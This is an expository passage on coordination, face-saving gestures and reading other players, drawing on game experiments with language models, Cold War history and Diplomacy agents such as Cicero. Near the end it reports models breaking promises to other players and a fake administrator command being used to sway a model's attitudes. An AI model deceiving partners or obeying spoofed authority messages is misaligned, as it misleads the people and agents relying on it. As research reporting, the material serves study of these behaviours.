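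Partners can disagree even when they base a code on alphabetical order, which looks more objective. Many models used it when Hayler and colleagues asked them to write programs for both players. Some programs matched "on" with the cat because they put "cat" before "dog" and wrongly put "on" before "off". Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0, and matched "off" with the cat. In German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so two models that both use alphabetical order could still disagree if they read the rules in different languages. The programs averaged 9.75 when the same model wrote both sides and −0.51 when different models did.

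Some models sent signals that could not have helped their partner. As senders, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal they saw. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light for both animals. It seems to have assumed that a copy would understand its signal, without first deciding what the signal meant.

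Language models do better when a signal resembles what it stands for. In another game, a player has to indicate one of the partner's cards by showing a card from their own hand. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, chose the card a person would choose in every round where the best clue was a matching feature or where the partner had to work out the answer by elimination. In rounds that combined the two, they did so 94% of the time. Players in this game had a reason to prefer one clue to another, whereas nothing favors either of the two codes for the light.

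### A "1" that meant two things

Hayler and colleagues saw similar failures in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers and a single life. In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which was useless, and a red 1, which could be played. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1", which pointed to both cards. It meant to identify the red one, since an earlier hint had already identified the yellow card as a 1.

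GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would hint only at cards that somebody would eventually play, which Hanabi players call the "Good Touch" principle. It concluded that both of its 1s were playable, chose the one with the older hint, and ended the game with a score of 0. The inference would have been sound if Gemini had followed the principle, but Gemini meant the hint more literally than GPT-5.2 took it. Playing the newly hinted card would have scored a point, so the players also lacked a shared rule about which card to play first.

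### More reasoning

Hayler and colleagues found that only some models are more likely to notice that their code is arbitrary when they reason for longer. The table shows how often three models removed the wall when they played the sender in Cat and Dog.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

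More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. It hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. The researchers found that with more reasoning, the smaller models more often wrongly concluded that a shared convention existed. General ability did not reliably predict performance either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and the small Qwen3-14B found the best strategy while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not.

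### Shared written principles

People who want strangers to coordinate often write down a rule. Hayler and colleagues give every agent a short text with its instructions, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It tells the agent to avoid a plan if the signals could be swapped for an equivalent set, or if two players in the same position could swap roles. It doesn't assign a meaning to any particular signal. Both codes for the light fail this test, so the remaining option is to remove the wall.

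With the definition, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every pairing. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games was much less reliable. But the definition can stop agents from working out a code when they have time. In a ten-round version of the game, players can learn from each round what a signal meant. The table gives the average scores of two models, each playing with a copy of itself.

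| Game | Score from always revealing | Grok 4.1 Fast, without and with the definition | GPT-5.2, without and with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 5 | −0.75 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ten rounds | 50 | 95.80 → 50.00 | 82.71 → 50.00 |

In the longer game, the definition lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score by about 48% and GPT-5.2's by about 40%, because both models gave up points to reveal the answer every time. Off-belief learning would have the same weakness at level 1, because an agent that treats past moves as random can't learn a code from them. The definition also didn't raise scores in the small version of Hanabi. It mostly helped models that chose each move as they went, while programs written in advance improved in only two of the games.

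The researchers then had a language model write and revise definitions, keeping those that improved coordination. The best one was about a third as long as the original and requires actions that "would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". This test is also useful in negotiation, since a concession that would look like an insult under another reasonable interpretation probably needs a few words of explanation.

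A written principle works only if the designers agree to use it. Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers would agree, which is reasonable when everyone gains from coordination. A rival may refuse, or may agree and then exploit the other side's predictable caution.

### Taking turns

Two parties can also disagree about who should give way. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, players at opposite ends of a tunnel have to get past each other through a spot with room for only one. A program by Claude Opus 4.5 made the player heading right wait, while one by GPT-5.2 gave that player priority. If Claude's program moved right and GPT-5.2's moved left, both would wait. If they swapped sides, both would try to enter at once, and the rules would block them. The researchers compare this to a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that each tried to yield to the other at a narrow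 passage. An observer might take the first deadlock for excessive politeness and the second for aggression, although the same two programs would produce both.

When a situation recurs, the parties can take turns. Suppose two friends want to spend their evenings together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Each gets 10 points from an evening together at their own favourite event, 7 from an evening together at the other's, and none from an evening apart. If they alternate, each averages 8.5. But one has to go to their less preferred event first, and the other has to recognise this as the start of a pattern and do the same next time.

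Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 on repeated games of this kind in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). When its partner alternated, GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred option, so the two often failed to coordinate. It could predict the partner's next choice when asked, but it began to alternate only once the researchers had it make this prediction before each move. Similarly, the informed car sellers knew what buyers wanted and still traded badly.

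GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. In the tunnel game, where players can adjust after each step, Grok 4.1 Fast always got past a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 failed in only 2% of games.

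## Gestures of goodwill and face-saving offers

When one side in a dispute has to give way, it may care about how that looks as well as what it loses. *Interaction Ritual* (Goffman, 1967) defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the stance others think he has taken. People lose face when something contradicts the impression they have been giving, and they save it by appearing not to have lost it. They give face when they arrange for someone else to look better than that person otherwise could.

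Goffman noted that people fear losing face partly because others may then feel free to ignore their feelings in future. Someone who will never meet those people again can bear a humiliation more easily.

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) built an influential theory on this idea. They divided face into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, which concerns "freedom of action and freedom from imposition" (quoted in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, 2024). Haggling threatens both, because turning down an offer implies it was poor, and a demand puts pressure on the other side.

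Speakers can soften such threats. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) lists the theory's four strategies. A buyer who wants to pay $70 could be blunt ("I'll give you 70"), show approval ("You've looked after it so well, could we say 70?"), play down the imposition ("I'm sorry to ask, but would you consider 70?") or hint ("It's a bit more than I'd planned to spend"). The choice depends on the size of the request, the speakers' relative power and how well they know each other.

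### How a face-saving offer works

An apology can be a gesture, a costly signal and a face-saving offer. Saying sorry is a gesture, since it expresses regret and changes little else. Paying compensation can be a costly signal too, if someone who meant to repeat the offence would be unwilling to pay. Goffman noticed that compensation also lets the injured party accept an explanation without seeming weak. This would be useful even if the injured party already knew the regret was sincere and so did not need a costly signal.

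A face-saving offer changes how backing down looks more than it changes what the party gives up. Let *v* be a party's gain from a deal compared with no deal, and *f* the cost of the face it would lose by accepting. The party accepts if

*v* − *f* > 0.

Suppose a seller would accept any price above $70 but has told a colleague, who is listening, that the price won't go below $80. Accepting $76 would make the seller look like a bluffer, which the seller would pay $8 to avoid.

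| Buyer's offer | Gain (*v*) | Lost face (*f*) | *v* − *f* | Seller's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $76 | 6 | 8 | −2 | Refuses |
| $79 | 9 | 8 | 1 | Accepts |
| $80, less $4 for paying today | 6 | 1 | 5 | Accepts |

The seller receives $76 under both the first offer and the last, but the last lets the seller tell the colleague that the price stayed at $80. Both sides do better with the discount than with a plain offer of $79, because the buyer saves $3 and the seller keeps some dignity. The discount only has to give the seller a respectable explanation, even if the colleague isn't fooled. If the colleague would treat it as a transparent excuse, *f* stays close to 8 and the seller refuses.

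A buyer who ignores the seller's need to save face will misjudge the seller's limit. If a seller whose reservation value is $70 refuses every plain offer below $78, the buyer may conclude that the reservation value is $78. The buyer can check by offering the same sum in a different form, since a change in the seller's answer would show that the money wasn't the obstacle.

A program that values only money, and assumes that its opponent does too, would treat $80 less a $4 discount as identical to $76, so it would have no reason to offer the discount. A chess program that values only winning would interpret a courteous draw offer from an opponent in a better position as a mistake, or as a sign that the opponent had overlooked something. Such a program could still learn to make face-saving offers if they changed how people replied, but it would have no reason to make one when the result was already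 certain.

People can also use face to exploit others. Goffman observed that some street salesmen present themselves in a way that will embarrass them unless the customer buys, so that a considerate customer buys to spare them.

### Humiliation and threats

In 1968, Bert Brown tested whether people would give up gains to restore lost face. Johnson (1971) reports in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* that Brown had a programmed opponent exploit the participants in a bargaining experiment. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and others that they had looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though this reduced their own gains.

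Johnson then studied how the need to save face affects responses to a threat. Twenty male students each played a nation moving across a map towards one of three goals, worth 3,000, 1,000 and 300 points, and were paid according to their scores. Their opponent, who worked for Johnson, could fine them and sent a note threatening a fine of 3,000 points if they went for the most valuable goal. An observer plotted each student's moves on a large wall map. For half the students the observer was a man, and for the other half it was a woman whom Johnson described as attractive, on the theory that male students would worry more about how they came across to her.

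| Response to the threat | Male observer | Female observer |
|---|---|---|
| Complied at once | 9 | 2 |
| Complied later | 1 | 4 |
| Never complied | 0 | 4 |

If the opponent carried out the threat, the fine would cancel the whole prize, so a student who expected the fine would do better to settle for the 1,000-point goal. The students watched by a woman saw the opponent as less greedy and more foolish than the others did. Johnson concluded that they had stopped seeing the threat as an attempt to win money and taken it as a personal attack. These students also thought it less important to avoid the fine, so some may have doubted that it would come. The experiment had ten students in each group and varied the need to save face very indirectly, so it is better evidence that an audience can change how people respond to a threat than of why it does.

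Johnson recommended making threats in private. This conflicts with the theory of audience costs, which holds that a public threat is more believable because backing down would embarrass the leader who made it. A public threat can be both more believable and harder to give in to. Suppose a state loses 3 by giving way and 10 by defying a genuine threat. If the state hears the threat in private and thinks there is a 50% chance it is genuine, its average loss from defiance is 5, so it gives way. Making the threat public might raise that probability to 80% and the average loss from defiance to 8. But if the state also loses 6 in face by giving way in public, its total loss from giving way is 9, so it stands firm.

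A mediator can reduce the loss of face, because a party can accept the mediator's proposal instead of yielding to its opponent. Johnson cites an experiment from 1970 in which the need to save face made agreement less likely unless an outsider intervened. However, in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, Johnson and Tullar (1972) found that bargainers with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Perhaps those who expect a mediator hold back their concessions until they can present them as the mediator's idea.

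### Symbols and honour between states

Leaders negotiate for states, so their audience may include a whole population as well as allies and rivals. O'Neill's *Honor, Symbols, and War* uses game theory to analyse symbols, honour, face, prestige, insults and apologies in international politics. In O'Neill's account, a symbolic event can be focal, meaning it draws both sides' attention to one of several possible self-sustaining outcomes.

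The Stag Hunt described earlier shows how a gesture could change what both sides do. Both do best by cooperating, but a side that cooperates alone gets nothing. With the rewards given there, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will cooperate is more than one-third. Two governments that each put this chance at 30% will both defect. If a public handshake raises it to 40% on both sides, both will cooperate. The handshake can work even if it requires no sacrifice and reveals nothing about the leaders' character, because each government saw it and knows that the other did. An insult with no material effect could have the opposite result by lowering the probability below one-third.

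Honour can make a promise believable, because a government that pledges its honour has something to lose by breaking its word. It can also make a compromise harder to accept. If a government has declared a border post a matter of national honour, it loses more than the land by giving up the post, and the other side may have to offer a dignified way out as well as good terms.

### Osgood's graduated steps

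In *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, published in 1962 during the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reduce tension between rivals who didn't trust each other enough to negotiate. The plan is now known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces that it intends to reduce tension, then describes a small conciliatory step and carries it out on schedule, in a way that the rival can verify. It invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing but does not demand one. It continues for a while even without a response, and takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates. It also keeps enough military strength to defend itself and responds in a limited way to any attempt to exploit it.

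Announcing a conciliatory step makes it harder to mistake for an accident or a retreat under pressure. Letting the rival choose how to respond protects its face, because it can make its own gesture without appearing to obey an ultimatum. Keeping the steps small limits the damage if the rival takes advantage. A state that makes three small concessions and gets nothing back loses far less than it might by dismantling its main defences at the start. However, a hostile state could also take small steps at little risk, so the early ones are weak evidence of good intentions.

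Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research in 1978 and concluded that it broadly supported the plan. In a typical experiment, a student plays a repeated game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner whose moves the researchers control. The partner announces a cooperative move and then makes it, and the researchers count how often the student cooperates in return. Such experiments can show that announcing a move and keeping one's word encourage cooperation. They are weaker evidence about governments, because the students risk little and don't have to defend their choices to a parliament or an army.

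*ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) includes Osgood's plan among the strategies that a language model agent can adopt at each turn of a simulated social encounter. The agent is instructed to announce a small unilateral step and invite the other side to reciprocate, without demanding it. The system learns which strategies a language model judge scores highly, and it raised overall scores by 16.6%. That gain comes from switching among many strategies, so it isn't evidence for Osgood's in particular.

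### Sadat in Jerusalem

In November 1977, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament, although the two countries were formally at war. The visit gave Israel a public form of recognition that Arab governments had refused it since 1948. This made it a political concession as well as a highly symbolic gesture, even though it moved no troops and changed no border.

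Sadat's 1977 visit to Israel was also a signal that harmed him politically. His foreign minister resigned in protest, and other Arab governments condemned the visit. A leader secretly preparing to attack Israel would have needed those governments as allies, so the visit would have hurt such a leader more than it hurt one who wanted peace. Israelis still had reason to doubt his intentions. Egypt had launched a surprise attack on them only four years earlier, and Israel's military chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the visit might be a deception.

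Israel could also have made the opposite mistake and taken the visit as a sign that Sadat would accept almost any terms. In his speech, Sadat demanded that Israel withdraw from all the land it had occupied in 1967 and called for a Palestinian state. He could also have mistaken a warm welcome for agreement. The two countries took another sixteen months to sign a peace treaty, which returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt but left the Palestinian question largely unresolved.

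As Osgood's plan recommends, Sadat announced his step and did not make it conditional on anything in return. He departed from the plan by taking a step that was large and hard to reverse. A small gesture would have been safer for him but much easier for the Israelis to dismiss.

### The missile settlement of 1962

To end the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev publicly agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island. Kennedy's brother Robert also privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within several months, provided that the Soviets kept this secret. When the Soviets put this understanding in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back. The United States removed the Jupiters in April 1963.

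The Jupiter missiles were already obsolete, so the United States lost little militarily by giving them up. But doing so openly, under a Soviet threat, would have embarrassed Kennedy at home and alarmed Turkey and other allies. In the formula, *f* was large if the trade was public and close to zero if it stayed secret. The promise not to invade Cuba helped Khrushchev save face too, because he could say that the missiles had served their purpose by protecting the island. But secrecy helped Kennedy at Khrushchev's expense, because Khrushchev could not show anyone that he had also won the removal of the Jupiters.

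Each side could easily have misread the other. Khrushchev first wrote privately, asking only for a promise not to invade Cuba, and then publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiter missiles as well. Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that hardliners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev, though he may just have seen a chance to get more. Khrushchev could have taken Kennedy's secret offer to remove the missiles as proof of desperation and held out for better terms.

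Until 1982, when former American officials publicly confirmed the private assurance, many people believed that Khrushchev had backed down in return for only the promise. A person or program learning from the public record before then would have concluded that firmness had worked by itself, and would have missed the concession that accompanied it.

### Recognising threats to face

Researchers have tried to get programs to recognise how a remark affects someone's face. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, labelled 296 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to a charity. A remark can raise or attack the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer, which gives eight possible "face acts". For example, criticising the hearer attacks their positive face, and refusing a request raises the speaker's negative face.

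The human annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A neural network trained on their labels scored 0.6 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed acts and false alarms. Among people who went on to donate, 36% of remarks raised the persuader's positive face, compared with 21% among those who didn't. Part of this difference is by definition, because agreeing to a request counts as raising the other person's positive face.

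The network predates today's language models, but better labelling would not be enough to recognise a face-saving offer. "$80, less $4 for paying today" contains no compliment, apology or hint. A program can recognise how the offer saves face only if it knows what the seller told the colleague. Context matters for threats to face too. Dutt and colleagues point out that a teacher who sets homework doesn't threaten the students' face, because setting homework is part of the job.

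Politeness also varies with language. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systems trained mainly on English tend to adopt the directness of English speakers. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), agents bargaining in Korean and in English threatened each other's face about equally often, but softened the threat more often in Korean. Agents running on Gemini also reached agreement about 25 percentage points more often in Korean. With Qwen3.7 Flash, the measured difference was about 14 points and the true difference could have been zero, though its sellers did concede more in Korean. The softer wording may have helped, but the language could have changed how the agents bargained in other ways.

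### Apologies between language models

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether language models can make or recognise a face-saving offer. The closest experiment, in *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), is on apologies. Four models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties, each against a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents what had supposedly happened in the last round. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

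GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral Large 3 also apologised after cooperating with an opponent that had defected. It did so in all 30 games in which it knew only the result of the last round. The opponent apologised too, and both then defected every time.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of the other agent's penalty as compensation. The table covers cases where one agent had defected against a cooperator, leaving the defector with a penalty of 0 and the cooperator with 10. The last two columns include only the games in which the defector compensated the cooperator.

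| Model | Games with compensation (of 30) | Average amount | Defector then cooperated | Other agent then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

A transfer of 5 makes the penalties equal, and Gemini's payments averaged exactly that. Mistral always paid, but the injured agent cooperated afterwards in only 1 of 30 games. With Claude, both agents cooperated after 3 of the 14 apologies with compensation and after 9 of the 16 without. Compensation was an unreliable sign of what an agent would do next, but these figures don't show whether it helped or hurt, because the agents chose for themselves whether to pay. Some messages also mixed up the two options. In one game from the first experiment, Claude proposed that both sides "cooperate"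 by choosing the option that meant defection.

The apologies were addressed only to the other agent, which had no audience to look weak in front of, so the experiment tests apologies as signals, not as ways of saving face. A more direct test of face-saving could use the seller whose colleague is listening. Researchers could tell a model playing the buyer what the seller had promised, and see whether it raised its offer or found a more dignified way to pay the same amount. They could then repeat the test without the colleague. If the model still made the same change, it would probably be following a habit of politeness rather than responding to the seller's need to save face.

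## Reading other players in Diplomacy

Researchers often use Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate freely and then act simultaneously, to study how people or programs interpret one another's moves. They can observe this many times in the game, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see how Khrushchev would have answered a different offer.

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rules. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres, and the number it controls determines how many armies and fleets it can keep. A player who captures 18 centres wins outright, though the remaining players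 can also agree to a draw.

Each year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and can promise anything, but their promises aren't binding. Everyone then writes an order for each of their units and reveals the orders at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet can convoy an army across water. There are no dice, and every unit is equally strong, so an attacker needs support to dislodge a defender.

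*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example in which a French army in Paris and a German army both try to enter Burgundy, and neither gets in. If a second French army in Marseilles supports the first, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont at the same time, the attack cuts off the support and Burgundy stays empty. France might think that Italy wanted Marseilles, when Italy only meant to help Germany.

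### An unrequested support order

Players can support one another's units without being asked. Suppose an English army has landed in Picardy, which borders both Paris and Burgundy. In the spring, France and Germany each order an army into Burgundy. England supports the French army without warning, so France takes Burgundy and leaves Paris empty. France then has to work out why England helped.

| England's possible reason | What England would probably do in the autumn |
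|---|---|
| A gift, perhaps in return for earlier help | Leave France alone |
| A request for an alliance | Ask France to support an English attack on Belgium |
| Preparation for an attack | Move from Picardy into Paris |

England gave up only one unit's turn to provide the support, and it had more reason to do so if it wanted Paris than if it was friendly, because the support drew the French army out of the city. The order therefore can't reassure France by itself. France can learn more from England's other orders. An attack looks more likely if an English fleet has entered the Channel, next to the French port of Brest. If the fleet has sailed towards Denmark, England is probably busy with Germany.

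Leaving a border empty can be equally ambiguous. Suppose Italy moves its army from Piedmont, next to Marseilles, back to Tuscany. The army now needs one turn to return by land and another to attack, so France gains a turn's warning. Italy may intend this as a gift or as a request that France keep out of Piedmont too, or it may just need the army against Austria. But if Italy has a fleet in the Gulf of Lyon, the fleet can convoy the army from Tuscany to Marseilles in a single turn, and the withdrawal gives France no warning.

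Researchers sometimes avoid the question of motive by classifying the orders themselves. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) treats support as evidence that two players are working together and attacks as evidence that they are working against each other. This method is reasonable over many turns, but it would count England's support as friendly even if England took Paris in the autumn.

### Signals when talk is forbidden

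In "no-press" or "gunboat" Diplomacy, players can't exchange messages, so they communicate through their orders. According to *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), a player can propose an alliance by supporting someone's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. No unit can enter Switzerland, so the order can't be a real attempt to go there.

Players can also send messages with other impossible orders. *DipLLM* (2025) gives the example of Russia supporting an English attack from Paris to London, from which the other players could infer something about Russia's priorities. Such an order moves nothing, and the unit loses the chance to do something useful. It works as a signal only if the software accepts invalid orders and shows them to everyone.

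These signals depend on conventions, so a program trained only against itself may not have learned them. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, a very strong gunboat Diplomacy agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a game in which Diplodocus moved early into one of Austria's home centres, which human players would often take as an act of war. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built up a navy early in the game. An opponent who assumed that Diplodocus followed human customs could have mistaken a tactical choice for a declaration of hostility.

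### How Cicero connected words and moves

Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, also had to negotiate in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combined a language model with a planning program. The planner chose an intent, the researchers' term for a set of moves for Cicero and the player it was talking to. The language model then wrote a message based on that intent. For example, if the intent had Cicero entering Bulgaria with the other player's help, Cicero might ask that player to support the move.

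To train the language model, the researchers needed an intent for each message in a large collection of human games. They couldn't just use the moves players made afterwards, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. So they had another model predict what the two players would do if the conversation stopped at that message, and trained this model only on exchanges that seemed truthful.

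Cicero also used conversations to predict what other players would do. It started from an estimate of how a human player would act after the same conversation, then adjusted the estimate for self-interest. With everyone else's moves held fixed, the predicted probability of an action *a* is proportional to

τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Here τ(*a*) is the probability based on human play, *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to the player taking it, and λ controls how much weight human play gets. Suppose England has promised to stay out of Paris, and people who say this keep their word 90% of the time. If taking Paris is worth 0.2 more to England than staying out, and λ is 0.1, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of about 7.4 and its probability goes from 10% to 45%. If Paris is worth only 0.05 more, the probability rises to about 15%. Cicero discounted promises that the speaker would gain by breaking,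 without ever deciding whether a message was a lie.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. They compared Cicero's plans after three different replies from England.

| England's reply | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|
| Agreed to leave the Channel if Cicero's fleet withdrew to the Atlantic | Withdrew the fleet and began moving armies off the coast, expecting England to leave with 85% probability |
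| Refused, saying it couldn't trust Cicero | Attacked Edinburgh and kept armies on the coast, expecting an attack with about 90% probability |
| Agreed to leave if Cicero also pulled armies out of Kiel and Holland | Withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place |

The third reply sounded as friendly as the first, but accepting its terms would have left Cicero open to attack. This is direct evidence that Cicero interpreted what other players told it, though it comes from a single, selected position.

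Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once. These results measure its overall play. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a conversation might affect a relationship later. For example, it could not consider whether England's support was the start of an alliance.

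### Strategy or communication?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's success depended on communication. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, letting three of the seven copies send messages in each game. The most helpful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the true effect could have been zero, whereas playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

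The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. A Cicero player won 20 of them, but Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. The centre counts are better evidence of its strength. Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did with all seven powers. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

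To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned moves before the talking began. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts on other people and 8.6% of their attempts on Cicero, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts on people. The 8.6% figure measures how often Cicero changed its moves, but not whether it had understood a proposal and sensibly turned it down.

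The study measured interpretation more directly by asking people to mark every message they thought was a lie. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. Yet a program that compared messages with moves flagged broken commitments more often for people than for Cicero, though only about half of its flags were correct. The players knew a bot was taking part and became good at identifying it, which may have made them more suspicious.

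Human players were also bad at detecting one another's lies. They told each other 45 lies, and the recipients caught five. Recipients marked 162 messages as lies, so about 3% of their suspicions were right, hardly better than the 2% expected from marking messages at random. People lied to Cicero more often, in about 5% of the messages they sent it. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players didn't expect Cicero to hold a grudge.

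### Detecting an offer that is too good to be true

A year later, some of the same researchers built a program to warn players about deceptive proposals. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's estimates of how good a position is for each player. When player *j* asks player *i* to make the moves *âᵢ* and promises *âⱼ* in return, the program compares what would happen if each of them did something else. It calculates three quantities:

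bait = *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *âⱼ*) − *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *âⱼ*)

switch = *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *âⱼ*) − *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *aⱼ*)

edge = *uⱼ*(*âᵢ*, *aⱼ*) − *uⱼ*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*).

*uᵢ* and *uⱼ* are the two players' expected future rewards, *aᵢ* is what the recipient would otherwise have done, and *aⱼ* is what the proposer might do instead of keeping the promise. Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient loses if the proposer cheats, and edge is what the proposer gains by cheating a recipient who accepts.

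Suppose England asks France to move from Paris to Burgundy and promises support, but has arranged for Germany to stay out of Burgundy so that England can take Paris. France's position is worth 0.20 if it ignores the offer, 0.24 if it accepts and England is honest, and 0.10 if it accepts and England attacks. The bait is the 0.04 France would gain if England were honest, and the switch is the 0.14 difference between England being honest and attacking. If the attack is worth 0.22 to England when France leaves Paris and 0.15 when France stays, the edge is 0.07.

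A neural network combined these numbers with the wording of the message to predict whether it was a lie. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies.

| Method | Flagged messages that were lies | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Program using Cicero's values | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B judging each message | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Earlier neural network | 26.3% | 17.1% |

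The program raised one false alarm, whereas the small language model wrongly flagged 412 truthful messages. On a larger collection of games, reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the program's alarms. The program missed about three-quarters of the lies in the first test, mostly because they contained no explicit moves, so a player who relied on it would be wrong to assume that an unflagged message is truthful.

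In the one false alarm, Germany told Russia about an Austrian plan, suggested a move and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but kept its word. The three quantities measure opportunity and temptation, and a generous offer between neighbours often creates both. The study does measure interpretation, but with a separate detector that wasn't playing the game or deciding how to reply.

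Predicting what other players will do is another way to measure interpretation. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested whether models predict Diplomacy orders better when they can see the messages that one player sent and received. The messages didn't help one trained model, and they raised another's accuracy by about one percentage point. This suggests that the models got little out of the messages they saw. It doesn't show that negotiation is uninformative, because one player's messages leave out most of the negotiations in the game.

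### Ordinary language models at the board

Cicero needed special training on human games. The software harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) lets ordinary language models play the full game by describing the board in text and listing the legal moves. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral Small. For four of the models, the researchers used GPT-4o to find promises in eight games per model and check whether the next set of orders broke them.

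| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| To defend or not attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| To attack together | 59.8% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayals and suggest that the models break the promises that would limit them most. But at least some of the broken promises may simply be mistakes, because a model can stay neutral by doing nothing but has to write a correct order to keep a promise of support. The game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders, and the researchers report that support orders were often invalid. An ally left without support might therefore mistake an invalid order for treachery. The promise tracking measures only how the models behaved, and different runs of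 the judge agreed only moderately about it.

Players can also misread restraint. Mistral Small at first ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, but only 24.1% after the researchers told it in the prompt that holding loses games. An opponent who took the idle armies for goodwill would have been mistaking an effect of the prompt's wording for a friendly gesture.

One of Duffy and colleagues' experiments measures interpretation. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations with them using one of six methods. Mistral Small played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies changed its attitude much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. Nothing on the board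 had changed, so Mistral Small was responding to words alone. The experiment recorded how it labelled Turkey afterwards, but not whether it stopped attacking.

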